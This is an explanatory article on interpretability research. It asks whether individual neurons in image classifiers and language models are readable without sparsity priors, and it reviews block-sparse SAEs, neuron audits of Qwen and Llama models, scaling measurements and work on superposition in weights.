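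Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other simple shapes. Their three block-sparse methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53%. The data fit the block-sparse model exactly, so the test favoured their methods. In a real image classifier, they found that known detectors of curves at different angles all read from a single continuous set of curves, so "curve" may describe the concept better than any one detector does.

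The drawback of block sparsity is that the rotation problem remains within each block. The penalty depends only on how many blocks are active, so rotating the directions inside a block doesn't change it. The method can identify the region where a concept lies, but the penalty gives no reason to prefer one set of axes within that region. The analyst also has to choose the block size.

Other proposals change what the prior assumes about time. The usual SAE objective sums the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty over tokens. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that each token's features are independent of the next token's, and that about the same number of features is needed throughout a text. In the language models they studied, activations varied in more and more dimensions as the text went on. If the limit on active features is too low for this variation, the SAE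 has to use different features for nearly identical activations.

Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to standard SAEs, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new, and applies the sparsity prior only to the new part. The predictable part followed slow changes, such as the boundaries between events in a story, which standard SAEs handled poorly. It also correctly followed sentences whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure. However, the method is designed to separate slow from fast information, so this separation in its output is not evidence that the language model itself separates them.

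## How readable are neurons in networks trained without these priors?

Readable neurons in ordinary networks would be evidence that concepts can emerge without a sparsity or locality prior. In 2017, Bau and co-workers introduced network dissection and found many units in ordinary image classifiers that matched named objects, materials and textures. When they rotated a layer's activations, fewer concepts had a matching unit, so the original axes were special even though no sparsity penalty had selected them. Later work found neurons that were harder to interpret. In 2020, researchers described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even less readable. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that in 2023 the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small language model scored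 0 out of 14 for readability, and a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In three studies from October and November 2026, researchers argued that neurons in large language models are much more readable than this.

Image classifiers like InceptionV1 have small convolution windows, so they can't be used to test whether locality is needed. Language models are better suited to this because a transformer neuron can take input from every channel of its token, has no position in space, and is normally trained without a penalty on its activity.

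### One main job per pole

In the language models that these studies examined, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u. Its activation is

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

SiLU stays close to zero when g is negative, so g works as a gate. With u = 2, the activation is 5.7 when g = 3 but only −0.3 when g = −3. When g is positive, the activation has the same sign as u, so g = 3 and u = −2 give −5.7. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the token's channels, as Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). A strong negative activation therefore adds the opposite of what a strong positive one adds.

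Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts the two signs separately and calls them poles. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. They also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Cammarata's automated tool also assigned this neuron unrelated jobs, but the tool used only the preceding text, and in many of those passages the next word was "boat". Counting only strong activations, in small samples, Cammarata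 estimates that closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures.

Counting poles separately makes neurons look more readable. If the 10% of poles without one main job were scattered at random, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated. Counting this way can therefore hide superposition. In the smallest toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a network stored two unrelated features in one dimension by giving them opposite signs. An audit by poles would record this superposition as two clean poles.

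### Cats, cars and V shapes

Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and now thinks its interpretation was wrong. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on Cammarata's essay, describes the new analysis. The older method generated the picture that excites a neuron most. Because InceptionV1's training photographs include so many cats and dogs, these pictures tended to include whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's role. Cammarata's team kept the generated pictures closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for what suppresses the neuron most. They found that the cat-and-car neuron is excited by V-shaped outlines, including a fox's face, a flame, the front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat, and suppressed by round shapes.

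On this reading, the neuron matches a concept people can name, a V-shaped outline, though not the kind of object researchers had been looking for. The team reinterpreted a second well-known case in the same way. InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car signal across a set of dog neurons, which researchers had taken as evidence of superposition. After tracing and ablating the connections, the team concluded that these neurons detect whether something symmetrical is facing the camera, which helps in recognising both cars and dogs.

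Other neurons that seem to mix concepts may have started with one and gradually extended to related ones. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, and gives the example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Almost any two things can be connected through enough intermediate steps, so a chain proposed afterwards is weak evidence. Cammarata has watched neurons develop this way during training, which is better evidence. But while this history explains why one neuron responds to all these things, it does not make them one concept. Someone who wanted to know whether a text was about home repairs still could not rely on a neuron that also responds to "iy".

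Architecture also affects how readable neurons are. When the researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Better tools do not account for the whole change, because retraining the original architecture still produces messy deep layers. Locality does not account for it either, because the original network already had convolution windows.

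Superposition theory predicts that a network will mix unrelated concepts when it has too few neurons. To test this, the team cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons remained readable but covered broader concepts. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

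These experiments are evidence against the idea that networks with limited capacity combine whichever features happen not to interfere. But they fit some of the toy models, because Elhage and colleagues also found that networks could merge features that tend to occur together when they lacked the capacity to represent them separately. Curves at neighbouring angles are related, as are different kinds of car, whereas most toy models use independent features. We would also need to know how much accuracy the ten-neuron version lost, because a network can keep its neurons readable by discarding concepts, as the toy networks did with dense data.

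Neurons aren't always the most readable directions in an image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the principal components of its activations. The components described the network's activity more completely, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. This is compatible with the results of Bau and co-workers, who compared neurons with random rotations, because neurons can be more readable than random directions but less readable than principal components.

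### How many activations a prediction needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, tests the neurons of one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few experts for each token. Processing each token uses only about 3 billion of the model's 35 billion weights.

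The researchers first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. In every layer and for every token, they kept the 320 strongest activations out of the 4,096 in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. At that rate, a hypothetical starting loss of 2.0 would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the right next token about 6% less probability.

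Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion by tracing circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, so an analyst can obtain sparse circuits without training a separate tool.

But needing few neurons at a time doesn't make a model's neurons readable, because superposition also works best when activity is sparse. Tigges and colleagues therefore examined what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive the neuron in a given passage and which later parts use its output, then grouped passages with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

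A mode is "one job" in a different sense from Cammarata's. Two passages about unrelated subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in the computation for both, regardless of how a reader would describe that part. Tigges and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity, but they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

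To check whether people could describe the neurons, they had AI agents run experiments and write a short description of each one. A second model used the descriptions in three tests:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that any repair could achieve.
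- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the best evidence of the three, because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model relies on. Telling relevant passages from random text is a much easier test. The description "US states" might pass it for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because random passages seldom mention any state. Writing text that excites a neuron shows that the description covers one thing the neuron responds to, but the neuron may also respond to others.

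The results also depend on which texts the researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports no experiments but lists kinds of text on which the descriptions might fail, including gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. The Colorado neuron, for example, would have appeared to have a single mode in a sample without tornadoes. To predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, people need descriptions that hold in those situations too.

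### What a neuron adds to the output

Most studies have described a neuron by the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what it contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on passages about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about the writer of the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds the token "John", but someone who read only the passages would conclude that it mixes computer security with religion. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not include the name.

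Because a neuron's vector is fixed, unrelated inputs are less of a problem if the vector has one clear meaning, but it could have several. A neuron that promoted both "John" and "river" would add an irrelevant concept whenever it fired for one of them. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's, which is a share of poles rather than cases. It is also a narrower measure, because it doesn't count the "John" neuron, which promotes one concept but takes inputs from unrelated subjects.

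They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs usually kept roughly the same meaning. They then chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text and steer the models' behaviour. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as methods that require training.

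Even when a neuron represents only one concept, other neurons may represent that concept too. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still work out from them how the model recalled it.

Llama-3.1-8B has no router, and nothing in its training explicitly encourages sparse activity. Its neurons are therefore better evidence than those of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that single neurons can correspond to concepts without an explicit sparsity prior.

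### Larger models use a smaller share but more neurons

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026), a pseudonymous group, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, 17 of them dense (without experts). They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured the share of each model's neurons needed per token. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

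| Dense family | Model sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The dense models also needed far more of their neurons than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported. Part of the gap arises because the 7.8% excludes one expert in their model, which is active on every token and which they left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons too, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%. Ranking all of the neurons together lowered it to 12%.

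The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, so even their strongest activations come from a narrow set of tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

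The study's measurements do not fully support its title. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a token even if each had one clear job, and inneratom-ai have yet to test Cammarata's 90% estimate. The fixed budget is also stricter for larger models because their loss starts lower. A 2.9% rise is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2, which may account for some of the increase. Even so, the numbers are a practical problem for anyone who hopes to explain a prediction by reading neurons, because 286,000 descriptions would make a long explanation even if each were clear.

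### Superposition between the neurons

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread). Interference weights are connections between interpretable parts that do nothing useful or make predictions worse.

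The clearest example involves the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model should predict "E". The input token influences this prediction partly through a direct path to the output. Multiplying the matrices along this path gives the strength of that influence on each possible next token, called a virtual weight. The largest virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect this connection has on the output can only increase the loss.

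Such a weight can arise because the connections between tokens share a limited number of channels. The model has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million direct connections from an input token to an output token. Each connection is the dot product of a vector for the input token and a vector for the output token, each with 256 numbers. The vectors contain only about 2.1 million numbers in total, so training cannot set every connection separately. Making "IN" favour its real continuations can also strengthen its connection to "utions". The researchers infer that superposition is responsible, because nothing in training would have made this connection large if it could have been set separately.

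This is evidence of superposition in the connections that pass through the shared channels, but not evidence that neurons mix concepts, because the direct path from "IN" to "utions" bypasses the neurons. The note assumes that neurons tend to be polysemantic and replaces them with the features of a transcoder, so it cannot settle the dispute with Cammarata.

When the researchers removed the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output, the loss rose by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The remaining circuit was still not simple, because the helpful virtual weights outnumbered the weights in the original model, and a virtual weight's size was a poor predictor of whether it helped. The connections between neurons may therefore be hard to read even when the neurons are readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim likewise found reliable descriptions for very few individual weights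 in dense models.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the shared channels but not in the neurons, which would make both sets of findings correct. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the channels, and that superposition in both places would create too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. She also cites a method that splits a model's weights into simpler components and finds fewer active components than there are neurons. If that count is right, these networks are not short of neurons, and the toy models that forced concepts to share neurons describe the channels better than they describe the neurons.

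### Sparse interactions and readable units

Sparsity can also appear in how a network's output depends on its input, whatever its neurons do. Ren and co-workers claimed in 2023 to prove that well-trained networks encode only a small number of "symbolic concepts". By a concept they mean an interaction among parts of one input, such as words or patches of an image. Let v(T) be the network's score for its answer when only the parts in T are visible. The interaction among the parts in a set S is

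I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, and |S| is the number of parts in S. For two words a and b, this is v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(nothing).

In an invented example, a network scores how positive a review is. It gives 0 to an empty text, −0.5 to "not" alone, −2 to "bad" alone and 1 to "not bad". The interaction between the two words is 1 − (−0.5) − (−2) + 0 = 3.5. It is called an AND-type interaction because it affects the score only when both words are visible. The score for any masked version of the input is the score for an empty input plus the sum of the interactions among the visible parts. This is true of every function, trained or not. The substantive claim is that only a few of the 2ⁿ possible interactions among n parts are large.

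The proof assumes that no interaction involves more than a certain number of parts, that the network becomes more confident on average as more of the input is visible, and that its confidence does not fall too steeply when parts are hidden. The first assumption alone rules out most interactions: with 20 parts and a limit of three per interaction, only 1,350 of about a million remain possible. The other two concern averages, in which opposite interactions can cancel. Adding an interaction of +5 between one pair of words and −5 between another leaves the averages unchanged, so a bound on the number of interactions must also depend on how far they cancel.

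These interactions need not be human concepts. A combination of three image patches may have no name, and dividing or masking the image differently would give different interactions. Some simple human concepts are also not sparse by this measure. If a network's score is 1 when a text mentions at least one of ten animals and 0 otherwise, the rule is easy to understand, but all 1,023 interactions among the ten words are nonzero, each either +1 or −1.

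More importantly, the interactions depend only on the network's outputs. If we rotate a hidden code and undo the rotation in the next layer, every score v(T) stays the same, and so does every interaction. A network with one concept per unit can therefore have the same sparse interactions as a network whose units each mix many concepts. Even if its assumptions hold, the proof does not show whether any neuron is readable.

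### Sparsity that nobody asked for

Dense language models are trained without a penalty on activity, but their activity is still uneven. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post, reports that neurons in the small language model Gemma-2-2B exceed an activity threshold only 10 to 25% of the time. The post describes this activity as highly distributed, which is true compared with a model that permits eight active neurons per layer. The effects of activity are more concentrated, as Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activations.

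Part of this sparsity comes from the architecture. SiLU keeps a neuron's output near zero when its gate is closed, and it acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations changes what the network computes. The gate is therefore a prior in the broad sense, even if its designers wanted better predictions and not readable neurons. It isn't enough by itself to make neurons readable, since InceptionV1's activation function also acts on each neuron separately, and the neurons in its last layer were still hard to read. In mixture-of-experts models, the router is a much stronger prior, because it switches off most of the neurons before anyone measures sparsity.

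Any given passage mentions few of the things a text could mention, so neurons that stand for single concepts will usually be inactive. Sparse activity may therefore be a consequence of readable neurons rather than their cause, much as Graham argued about networks trained on images. Results from the toy models suggest that sparse data favour separate neurons only if there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and Linsefors's argument implies the same for large language models.

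The neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are evidence that networks can learn readable neurons without an explicit sparsity penalty. More sparsity can still help, since descriptions predicted neurons' activity much better in Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina's model with eight active neurons per layer than in their dense models. These scores cannot be compared with the 95% that Tigges and colleagues report, because the two groups used different models, descriptions and test passages.

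Sparse activity is not always necessary either. In the networks of Whittington and colleagues, different neurons represented different factors, even though those factors were present in every input. Language models may contain such neurons, for example ones that encode a token's position in the text. Tests that keep only a neuron's strongest activations are poorly suited to finding them, because these neurons carry information at every level of activity.
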